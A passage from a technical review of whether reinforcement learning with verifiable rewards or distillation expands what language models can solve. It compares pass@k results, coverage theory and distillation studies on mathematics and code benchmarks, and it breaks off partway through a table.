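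Simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets are provably coverage-preserving, as is the squared-loss method behind the Kimi models, which resets its reference implicitly. For the PPO variant without clipping, the number of steps grows roughly as C/ε³. These full guarantees hold only when the features are fixed, the logits and the reward are both linear in those features, and a whole answer is treated as a single choice.

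Huang and colleagues compared fixed and periodically reset references in a small numerical run. They widened the reward gap to 0.2 and started the best answer at a probability of 1/16 to make the plateau easier to see. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. With a penalty about 30 times as strong and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911 steps, and with a reset every 10 steps it took 520. Several larger training recipes, including those of DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, also reset the reference periodically, but this run had only 102 possible answers, so it provides little evidence of how much resets contribute there.

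Resets preserve the base model's existing ability to produce an answer. For the one-in-a-million answer in the previous section, C is a million, so the upper bound on the resources required grows accordingly. A guarantee that the answer stays at least half as likely as before still allows its probability to fall to one in two million.

### Collapse under pass-or-fail rewards

The theorem depends on a second answer that earns slightly less than the best. Most of the RLVR experiments in this literature give a reward of 1 or 0, so the average reward on a prompt is the probability of a correct answer. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses this fact in a proof, where the expected policy gradient is the gradient of that probability. With exact gradients, small steps and separate logits for each prompt, training therefore can't make a prompt's correct answers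 rarer in total. The theorem's conditions return when rewards include partial credit or come from a learned reward model.

Individual correct answers can still disappear. Suppose the good answer in the illustration also earns a reward of 1, making it a second correct solution. By the time the pass rate has risen from 50% to 99%, the solution that started at 10% has fallen to 0.27%. Exact reweighting would have kept it a quarter as likely as the more common solution, at about 20%. This loss doesn't show in the prompt's pass rate, but it could matter on harder problems where only the rarer method works.

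Sampling adds to the effect. A group of eight rollouts would contain that rarer solution only about 2% of the time, and every update on the common solution makes the rarer one even less likely. Updates on other prompts can do the same because they change the same parameters. These effects could explain why RL-trained models stopped solving some questions in Wu and colleagues' tests, although Huang and colleagues deliberately excluded such effects from their theorem.

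### Lower bounds on exploration from a base model

Other work has examined whether a better algorithm could avoid the sampling needed to find answers that start out rare. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study algorithms that can learn about a language model only by sampling from it. They count samples separately from reward queries because checking an answer may take much more work than generating it.

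They measure coverage by the largest ratio between an answer's probability at the KL-regularized optimum and its probability under the base model. In the six-choice example with β = 0.05, this ratio is about a million. They prove that, on some problems with a maximum reward of 1 and enough adjustable parameters, any such algorithm needs a number of samples on the order of this ratio or e^(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller. The only exception is an algorithm that checks at least an eighth of all possible answers.

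In the proof, only one of many possible answers is good, and the algorithm has to find it. It can either keep sampling from the base model until that answer appears or search through parameter settings until one makes the answer likely. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The number of reward queries need not grow in the same way. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many answers from the base model but at first checks only those whose features differ enough from what it has already seen. This reduces the number of checks but not the number of samples. Ordinary methods that check whatever the current model produces can require many of both. Under a further assumption about the form of the optimum, exploring token by token replaces the ratio for whole answers with one for single tokens, which would be about 10 instead of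 a million in the six-choice example.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find that the number of reward queries depends on the base model. According to Huang and colleagues, their lower bound covers linear models that write one token at a time, and the number depends on how likely the base model is to answer correctly.

These are all worst-case results for simplified models, and they assume that the algorithm receives no part of the answer as a hint. For problems structured as a tree of reasoning steps, Huang and colleagues cite a result by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) in which hints reduce the growth in the number of queries from exponential to polynomial in the depth of the tree.

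## Base, RL-trained and distilled models compared over many attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) directly compares RL and distillation, starting both from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B. The RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. Each step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, so the model produced over 5 million answers in total. The distilled model was trained for two to three passes over about 800,000 answers generated with the reasoning model R1, and had no RL of its own.

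| Benchmark | RL-trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote over 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), one attempt | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), one attempt | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), one attempt | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, but almost all of these scores are single-attempt accuracies. The exception, the majority vote, counts a problem as solved only if the correct answer is the most common one, whereas pass@64 requires just one correct answer in 64 attempts. A model that gives the right answer 5 times and the same wrong answer 20 times would fail the vote but pass under pass@64. The scores therefore show that the distilled model was more reliable, but not whether the RL-trained model could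 have solved the same problems with more attempts.

The teacher, R1, had also learned partly through RL. It comes from a model with 671 billion parameters, and training that model with RL alone raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. So the comparison is between RL on a smaller model and imitation of a much larger one that RL had already improved.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained using GRPO. The training used two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only a correct final answer. The comparison also included two RL-trained models that do well on competition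 problems, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The test problems ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024. For code and for mathematics with images, the models had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation before RL.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed most answers to run to 16,384 tokens. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. The curves therefore reflect the answers the models can produce under these settings.

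The RL-trained models were ahead when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, many from physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the stronger RL-trained models began with a lead of nearly 30 points but lost it as the number of attempts grew. The code and image tests showed the same pattern.

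Two problems are enough to produce such a crossing. Suppose RL raises the success rate on one from 20% to 90% and lowers it on the other from 1% to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Measured success rates on Minerva changed similarly. After RL, there were more problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, fewer that it solved occasionally, and more that it never solved.

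### Coverage during training

Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves to follow the change over time. They used 2,000 competition-level problems for training and held out 821 similar ones for testing. The table shows their GRPO run.

| Training step | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
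| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so most of the drop in test pass@256 came after pass@1 had nearly levelled off.

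The run sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per step, which came to about 230 rollouts per training problem. If the base model solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training on other problems didn't change that rate, those rollouts would have had only about a 21% chance of including a success. Test pass@256 varied little across six RL algorithms, from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

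Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a batch of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20. They had 19 in common, so RL gained one problem and lost four. These counts are small, and whether a model solves a problem it very rarely gets right can depend on chance.

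Finally, they tested whether the base model would be likely to write the RL-trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A low value means the text is predictable to the model. The RL-trained model wrote 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on these answers was as low as on the most predictable of its own answers.

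Two problems are very little evidence for the conclusion that RL's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Perplexity is also a weak test for rare behaviors, because it averages over all the tokens. In a 1,000-token answer, the six unusual choices from the earlier example would make the answer a million times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 1.4%. An answer can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if it depends on a method that the base model almost never carries out to the end.

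### Which limit holds the models back

Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the base model, in their own training runs, and the models still failed to gain coverage. The penalty therefore can't explain the lack of gains in these runs. When they added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell well below that of the run without it, so the penalty did not preserve rare solutions.

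A penalty this weak should barely affect the optimum. By the whole-answer formula derived earlier, moving all the probability onto a one-in-a-million answer would add a penalty of 0.014 and gain a reward of 1. The fall in pass@128 must therefore come from the path that training took or from variation between runs, which a single ablation can't rule out.

This leaves sampling as the more likely limit, for the reasons given earlier. With 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, pass@128 improved slightly, as this explanation predicts. This is only weak support, because the run stopped after 220 steps, before its pass@1 had levelled off, and the table above shows that coverage is higher earlier in training anyway. Other limits remained, such as clipped updates and short training.

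DeepSeek-AI's 32-billion-parameter run lasted much longer. It used a penalty weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so a fixed reference model can't explain why the run fell so far behind distillation.

Reduced variety in the output explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Wu and colleagues found that entropy per token rose after RL in two of the models they tested, while the variety of final answers fell in every comparison. A model may therefore vary its wording but keep reaching the same answer, and a higher temperature does not necessarily fix this.

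### How reliable the crossings are

Two models' pass@k curves can appear to cross by chance. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that estimates at neighboring values of k reuse the same sampled answers, so separate error bars can't establish that one curve has crossed the other. Yang's test builds a 95% confidence band for the difference between the two models over all k at once. It counts a crossing as real only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

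Yang retested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with 128 answers each. All four curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the criterion, and it did so narrowly, but not after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings may still be real, because Yang estimated that one comparison of similar size had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss.

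The maximum answer length can also create or hide a crossing. A base model often writes longer, less focused solutions, and an answer that reaches the limit before stating a result counts as wrong. Yang compared the RL-trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on the same problems under three length limits. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens, they crossed, but without statistical support. At 32,000 tokens, the crossing met the criterion.

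For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. All four RL-trained models in this test started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| RL-trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
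| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

So a real loss of coverage can occur, but it was small in these models and did not occur in all of them. None of the four gained much at k = 128 either.

#### Why some problems become unsolvable

RL makes some hard problems easier to solve and others harder. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, Yang counted 105 successes on one and none on the other. Problems that a starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts typically became two to seven times as easy to solve, excluding those that the trained model no longer solved at all. But the trained models had no successes on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting models could solve, and these problems accounted for the entire loss at large k. On them, the trained models kept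 giving the same wrong answer, which was often already the starting model's most common one.

Yang attributes the split to how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% on two problems. On the first, the remaining 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, while on the second it all belongs to a single wrong answer. If training sharpens the distribution by squaring every probability and rescaling, the correct answer rises to 53% on the first problem and falls to 1.2% on the second. A reward for correctness then adds the same amount to the correct answer's log-odds in both cases, which may be too little to offset the drop on the second. The exact reweighting discussed earlier could not produce these losses because it has no sharpening step.

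Finite sampling may add to the problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a simplified model with two kinds of solution, in which training can settle on the wrong kind before any rollout contains the rare correct one. It predicts that losses will be concentrated on problems the base model solves only occasionally, which fits Yang's counts.

Training that improves a model on some problems can also make it worse on others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across many prompts. Once those strategies have specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. For example, shifting probability from a method that solves 5% of problems to one that solves 60% raises the average but lowers the success rate on problems that only the first method solves. The result assumes a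 fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't cover training that creates a new strategy.

An RL-trained model can still keep its lead over many attempts. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications of programs, first through SFT and then through RL. Within 256 attempts, it solved 85.7% of the test problems after SFT and 96.3% after RL. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed one that the SFT model solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, partly because the RL-trained model had few problems left to solve, so more attempts might have narrowed it further.

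### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses could also inflate the base models' scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve about 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts. A language model that writes out a solution doesn't guess uniformly, but faulty reasoning can still end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the grade-school set GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes answer them without reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for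 four of six. These checks show that the base model's rare successes often came from sound reasoning, although the AIME sample is tiny.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it with RL. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much weaker on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model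 soon reached correctly reasoned solutions too, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

The measure depends on an 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used to check each solution several times. They confirmed some of its verdicts by hand and list its potential for error as a limitation. If this judge wrongly accepted flawed solutions, the errors would accumulate over 1,024 attempts and tend to close the gap, so they probably don't explain it. Wrong rejections are a bigger concern, because the gap would widen if the judge rejected the base model's untidy but valid reasoning more often than DAPO-32B's.

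Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, even though the reward checks only the answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30%. In a large group of rollouts, GRPO then gives answers with correct reasoning an average weight of about +1.1 and those with flawed reasoning about −0.1. The proof requires that some rollouts in the group succeed and others fail, so it shows how training can strengthen sound reasoning that the model already samples, but it doesn't apply to problems on which every rollout fails.

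Dragoi and colleagues show why pass@k weights rare successes so heavily. It is an average of their Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, with weights that shift toward τ = 0 as k grows. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on values of τ below 1%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on harder or altered versions. The starting model solved 1.1% of the test problems in at least 80% of its attempts, and the GRPO-trained model solved 12.0%. That is a large improvement in reliability, but it has little bearing on whether the starting model could already produce a behavior, because a few sound solutions are enough to show that it could.

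Yue and colleagues found crossings in code, where luck matters much less, which is evidence that luck doesn't explain the whole effect. However, Yang found no statistically supported crossing in code for two RL-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters when answers could run to 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both models scored below their starting model at every k, so code tests also need a suitable limit on answer length.

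### What the distilled model received

Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's answers. Its pass@k curve lies well above the base model's at every k. Oat-Zero-7B, trained with RL from the same base model, beat the base model at small k but lost that lead as k grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, while current RL methods remain bounded by the base model.

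The distilled curve is good evidence that imitation can extend accessible support. It is weaker evidence about how the two training methods compare, because the distilled model received far more outside information. Its 800,000 training examples contained complete solutions from a much larger model and covered mathematics, code, science and general tasks. The gain could come from the teacher's way of reasoning, from facts and methods that the base model didn't know, or from practice on a wider range of problems. Kim and colleagues try to separate reasoning habits from knowledge, but a fair comparison also needs to train both methods on the same problems.

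DeepSeek-AI's comparison reduces one of these differences, since its RL run also covered mathematics, code and science and produced over 5 million rollouts. The distilled model still solved more AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt than the RL-trained model did by majority vote over 64 attempts. But the RL-trained model learned only from its own rollouts, generated with 32 billion parameters, while the distilled model learned from the solutions of a 671-billion-parameter model.

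## Whether a teacher passes on reasoning habits or knowledge

Kim and colleagues tried to separate what a student gains from a teacher's reasoning habits, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, from what it gains from the teacher's knowledge, such as theorems and formulas. They used the base models Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, with questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems with 7,500 training questions, and the 500 test questions of MATH-500. They sampled 256 answers to each question and compared the models' success rate on it before and after training.

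### Gains by difficulty under RL

Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on all 7,500 training questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they used Oat-Zero, a public version that its developers had trained with a variant of GRPO on the harder MATH questions. RL raised test accuracy from 60.6% to 74.2% in the smaller model and from 54.9% to 63.6% in the larger one, but test pass@256 changed by at most 0.2 points. Pass@256 had little room to rise, since the smaller base model had already solved all but 14 test questions at least once in 256 attempts.

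On the training questions, the gain from RL depended heavily on how often the base model had already succeeded.

| Correct answers out of 256 before RL | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 points |
| 1–4 | +0.6 points |
| 17–64 | +24.7 points |
| 65–128 | +36.6 points |

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that easier questions drive the updates. A group of rollouts affects an update only if it contains both successes and failures, so a question that the model rarely solves seldom has an effect. If the model solves a question 37% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight rollouts contain both. All questions share the same parameters, so these updates also change the answers to hard questions. For example, RL may strengthen direct substitution into a formula because it works on easy questions, which makes a case-by-case argument less likely on a hard question that needs one.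 The single-prompt theory of lost answers does not include this interference between questions.

The test results clearly show that RL did little for hard questions, but they don't show that it made the model worse at them. The smaller base model had solved 18 of the test questions one to four times in 256 attempts. After RL, four of these questions moved to a higher band, 11 stayed in the same band and three fell to zero. Chance could explain the three that fell. A model that solves a question twice in 256 attempts on average would fail all of another 256 attempts about 13% of the time, even with no RL in between. If the 18 questions were spread evenly between one and four successes, two or three of them would fall to zero in a repeat test.

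Kim and colleagues also found that final answers became less varied at every difficulty level, which fits their explanation. A run on only the hard questions would test it more directly, but they did not try one.

### Training on the base model's own answers

Kim and colleagues next asked whether SFT on a model's own correct answers could replace RL. They fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers per training question. They then fine-tuned another copy on the RL-trained model's answers.

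| Training of the base model | 1.5B, training questions | 1.5B, test questions | 3B, training questions | 3B, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 62.6% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| SFT on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 58.7% |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 64.5% |
| RL | 80.9% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 63.6% |

These results complicate the claim that RL only reweights what the base model already produces. With a pass-or-fail reward and a negligible KL penalty, exact reweighting would produce the same distribution as sampling from the base model and keeping the correct answers. Yet SFT on those answers raised the smaller model's test accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than the 2-point difference between two measurements of the same base model (60.6% and 62.6%). In the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT on the base model's correct answers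 and SFT on the RL-trained model's answers both led to 73.6% accuracy on the training questions, but the second led to test accuracy 5.8 points higher.

Kim and colleagues conclude that RL produced high-quality answers that were absent from the base model's output. They did not measure how often the base model writes such answers, so the answers may have been rare rather than absent. If one correct answer in 50 had the useful style, a set of eight correct answers would include one only about 15% of the time, but RL could make the style more common over many updates. RL also learns from wrong answers, which this kind of SFT discards. One could distinguish these possibilities by fine-tuning on the base model's samples that most resemble the RL-trained model's answers.

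Part of the smaller model's gain may also come from format. Its RL-trained version received a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed result, while the base model received only the question. The two 3-billion-parameter models received the same prompt, so a difference in prompts can't explain their results.

After RL, the models' answers were about as long as before and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so the improvement did not come from longer answers or more visible reflection. RL changed how the models answered and made them more accurate, but it did not noticeably increase the number of questions they could solve within 256 attempts.

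### A student trained only on solvable questions

For their main comparison, Kim and colleagues tested two distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek trained and released the first, using about 800,000 answers by R1. Kim and colleagues trained the second, which they call the reasoning-only model. They first removed every MATH training question that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then wrote eight answers to each remaining question, and they fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct ones. Because the base model could already solve these questions, they argue that the teacher's answers added reasoning patterns but no new knowledge.

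Both students became more accurate. The reasoning-only model reached 68% on MATH-500, compared with 60% for the base model. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's model solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) within 256 attempts, and the base model solved 17 (56.7%). The base model's score was the same after 512 attempts. The reasoning-only model did better than the base model when both had few attempts, but the base model caught up and overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The same happened with Qwen2.5-3B.

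DeepSeek's model improved at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model had never solved. The reasoning-only model improved mainly on questions that the base model already solved fairly often, and it became worse on many hard ones. Of the 18 test questions that the base model had solved one to four times, the reasoning-only model never solved seven, well above the two or three expected by chance, while DeepSeek's model never solved two. Of the 34 questions with five to 16 successes, ten fell to a lower band in the reasoning-only model and none did in DeepSeek's. Training can therefore make a model worse on hard questions even when the model imitates a teacher instead of learning from its own samples.

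Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it introduces new knowledge. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two students differed in much more than knowledge. The filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500 questions, leaving at most about 29,000 training examples, while DeepSeek's training set was roughly 27 times as large and included code and science. The teachers and the sampling settings also differed. The reasoning-only model was less accurate than the RL-trained version of the same base model, so it may have only partly learned its teacher's habits.

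The filter also doesn't reliably exclude knowledge. The base model may have solved a question by a lucky guess or a clumsy method, while QwQ-32B solved it with a theorem the base model didn't know. No one checked which facts DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained, either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs stricter control over knowledge. A fairer test would use the same teacher and the same number of examples for both students, and vary only whether the data included questions the base model couldn't solve.

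### Reasoning habits from 920 examples

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed that a small dataset can greatly improve the accuracy of the much larger base model Qwen2.5-32B. They had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They then fine-tuned the base model for five passes on all the solutions, including the 15% or so that were wrong. They compared the result with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base model with RL, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

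| Benchmark | Distilled | DAPO-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 61.2% | 50.6% | 41.9% | 27.3% | 16.8% |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 82.7% | 71.3% | 65.9% | 48.7% | 46.9% |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics), pass@1 | 34.6% | 13.8% | 20.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| HMMT February 2025, pass@8 | 65.0% | 28.3% | 38.3% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
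| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 60.0% | 48.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 34.9% |

The 920 solutions probably didn't supply much knowledge, especially about the biology, physics and chemistry in GPQA Diamond. Some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers, since changing the prompt alone could lower the base model's AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 4.7%. But format can't explain the large lead over the RL-trained models on competition problems.

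Hu and colleagues attribute that lead to flexible reasoning. On AIME 2024, the distilled model frequently wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. Using GPT-4o to label the answers, they counted nearly eight attempts at a new approach per answer by the distilled model. The same words were rare in the base model's answers and remained rare after RL, which mostly shifted the frequency of mathematical terms the base model already used. The sampling argument predicts this for a behavior that the base model almost never produces. The distilled model's answers were also much longer, at about 14,000 tokens on average compared with 7,900 for DAPO-32B, so it had more room to find and correct mistakes.

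To test whether the words themselves mattered, Hu and colleagues prevented the distilled model from writing them. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as DAPO-32B's, and the number of new approaches per answer fell from 7.9 to 4.4, though the ban may also have disrupted its writing in other ways. In some answers the model wrote equivalent expressions of doubt in Chinese, so it had learned more than a set of English words.

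This result is consistent with that of Kim and colleagues, whose reasoning-only model also became more accurate. The curves that Kim and colleagues compared crossed only as the number of attempts grew, and Hu and colleagues report pass@k only up to k = 8. Hu and colleagues' base model might still have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

Distillation on a small set of examples doesn't work for every student or teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher's answers to 1,000 AIME questions did not improve its grade-school mathematics. It also reports that DAPO-32B outperformed a distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B, the reverse of the result above.

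Some of what a student seems to learn from its teacher may also come from the student itself. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the sentences in distilled models' answers and attributes most of them either to the teacher or to patterns the student already had, which distillation made more likely. The early parts of correct answers relied more on the teacher's sentences than those of wrong answers did, so strengthening the student's own patterns did not always help.

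### Separating facts from skills

Several studies from 2026 examine the same question with on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes an answer, and the teacher provides its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student learns to match them, so it gets detailed guidance on text it wrote itself.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that teachers with additional RL training improved their students far more than teachers from the same training pipeline as the student. They attribute the difference to "new knowledge", by which they mean anything the teacher gained from RL, while Kim and colleagues use the term for mathematical content from outside. In another experiment, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL, and the teacher was the same model before RL. The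 student lost all its gains from RL. It fell to about the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had not been through RL, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student learned the teacher's way of reasoning, even when this made it worse.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether students learn from teachers' correct solutions. They compared two teachers for Qwen3-1.7B, one trained with RL and a larger one without the additional RL. They selected 7,000 mathematics problems that both teachers had solved in one attempt and 7,000 that both had failed. The student's average accuracy on six competition benchmarks started at 13.0%. With the RL-trained teacher, it rose to 26.4% after training on the solved problems and 26.7% after training on the failed ones. With the larger teacher, it reached only 13.2%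 and 14.2%. Whether the teacher could solve the training problems therefore made almost no difference, which suggests that the student learned a general way of reasoning. Like Hu and colleagues' results, these show the student's accuracy but not what it could solve in many attempts.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses an artificial task to control facts and skills separately. Each fact is a random table that gives an output digit for every pair of input digits, so a model can learn it only by memorizing it. The skill is combining several lookups. In a chain, each lookup uses the result of the one before. In a tree, the model must work out separate branches, remember their results and combine them later.

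Researchers taught four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters the contents of 20 tables and how to follow chains of lookups. They then trained two teachers from each model. One learned to follow trees of lookups, using only the same 20 tables, and the other learned five new tables. After on-policy distillation from the tree teacher, students correctly answered 79% of questions with unfamiliar tree shapes, with a pass@32 of 88%. Students whose teacher had no additional skill answered 0.7% correctly. Students of the teacher that learned new tables correctly answered only 13% of single lookups in those tables, with a pass@32 of 16%.

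The tree teacher knew no more facts than its students, so a new skill alone made previously inaccessible questions solvable. This contradicts Kim and colleagues' conclusion that distillation extends a model's abilities only through new knowledge. But their filter had removed every question that the base model couldn't solve, including many of the examples most likely to teach a new method. Their result fits a different explanation, that practice on questions a model can already solve does little to make new ones solvable, whether the model lacks a fact or a skill.

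On-policy distillation fails to pass on facts mainly because of its loss function. It usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which weights each difference from the teacher by the student's own probability. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward KL divergence, the direction SFT also uses, accuracy on the new facts rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made almost no difference. Ordinary distillation on a teacher's answers can therefore pass on facts as well as skills.

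Tang and Yang explain that reverse KL hardly penalizes a student for missing a token if the student gives that token negligible probability. Suppose the student puts almost all its probability on a wrong digit and one in a million on the right one, while the teacher puts 0.01% on that wrong digit and almost all the rest on the right one. Reverse KL then pushes the right digit's logit up by only about 0.00002, compared with nearly 1 under forward KL. If the student instead spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, and the teacher gives each wrong one 0.01%, the pushes are similar, at about 0.83 under reverse KL and 0.90 under forward KL. The explanation therefore works best for confident mistakes. It may be incomplete, because Tang and Yang report that their students remained unsure between several digits.

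A similar but weaker pattern appeared outside the artificial task. A teacher that had learned 809 facts from 2026 answered 85% of questions about them correctly, but the accuracy of its student, based on Qwen3-4B, fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher raised the same base model's accuracy on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. The fact teacher's student also gained four problems on that test, so some of the improvement may not have come from the mathematics teacher's skill.

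## Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same starting model

A comparison of imitation and RL is fairer when both methods use the same base model and the same problems. Wu and colleagues ran such a comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as part of a wider study of which questions a model starts or stops solving after training.

### Questions kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sample the same number of answers to each question from the base model and the trained model. They count a question as solved by a model if at least one of its answers passes the check. This sorts the questions into four groups: those that both models solve (kept), only the trained model solves (gained), only the base model solves (lost), and neither model solves (never solved).

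For example, Wu and colleagues tested a model before and after RL on the 272 questions of Minerva, with 256 answers per question. Both versions solved 138 questions, only the trained model solved another 12, only the base model solved another 34, and neither solved the remaining 88. The total solved therefore fell from 172 to 150 after RL. They calculated four rates from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
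|---|---|---|
| Retention | kept / solved by the base model = 138/172 | 80.2% |
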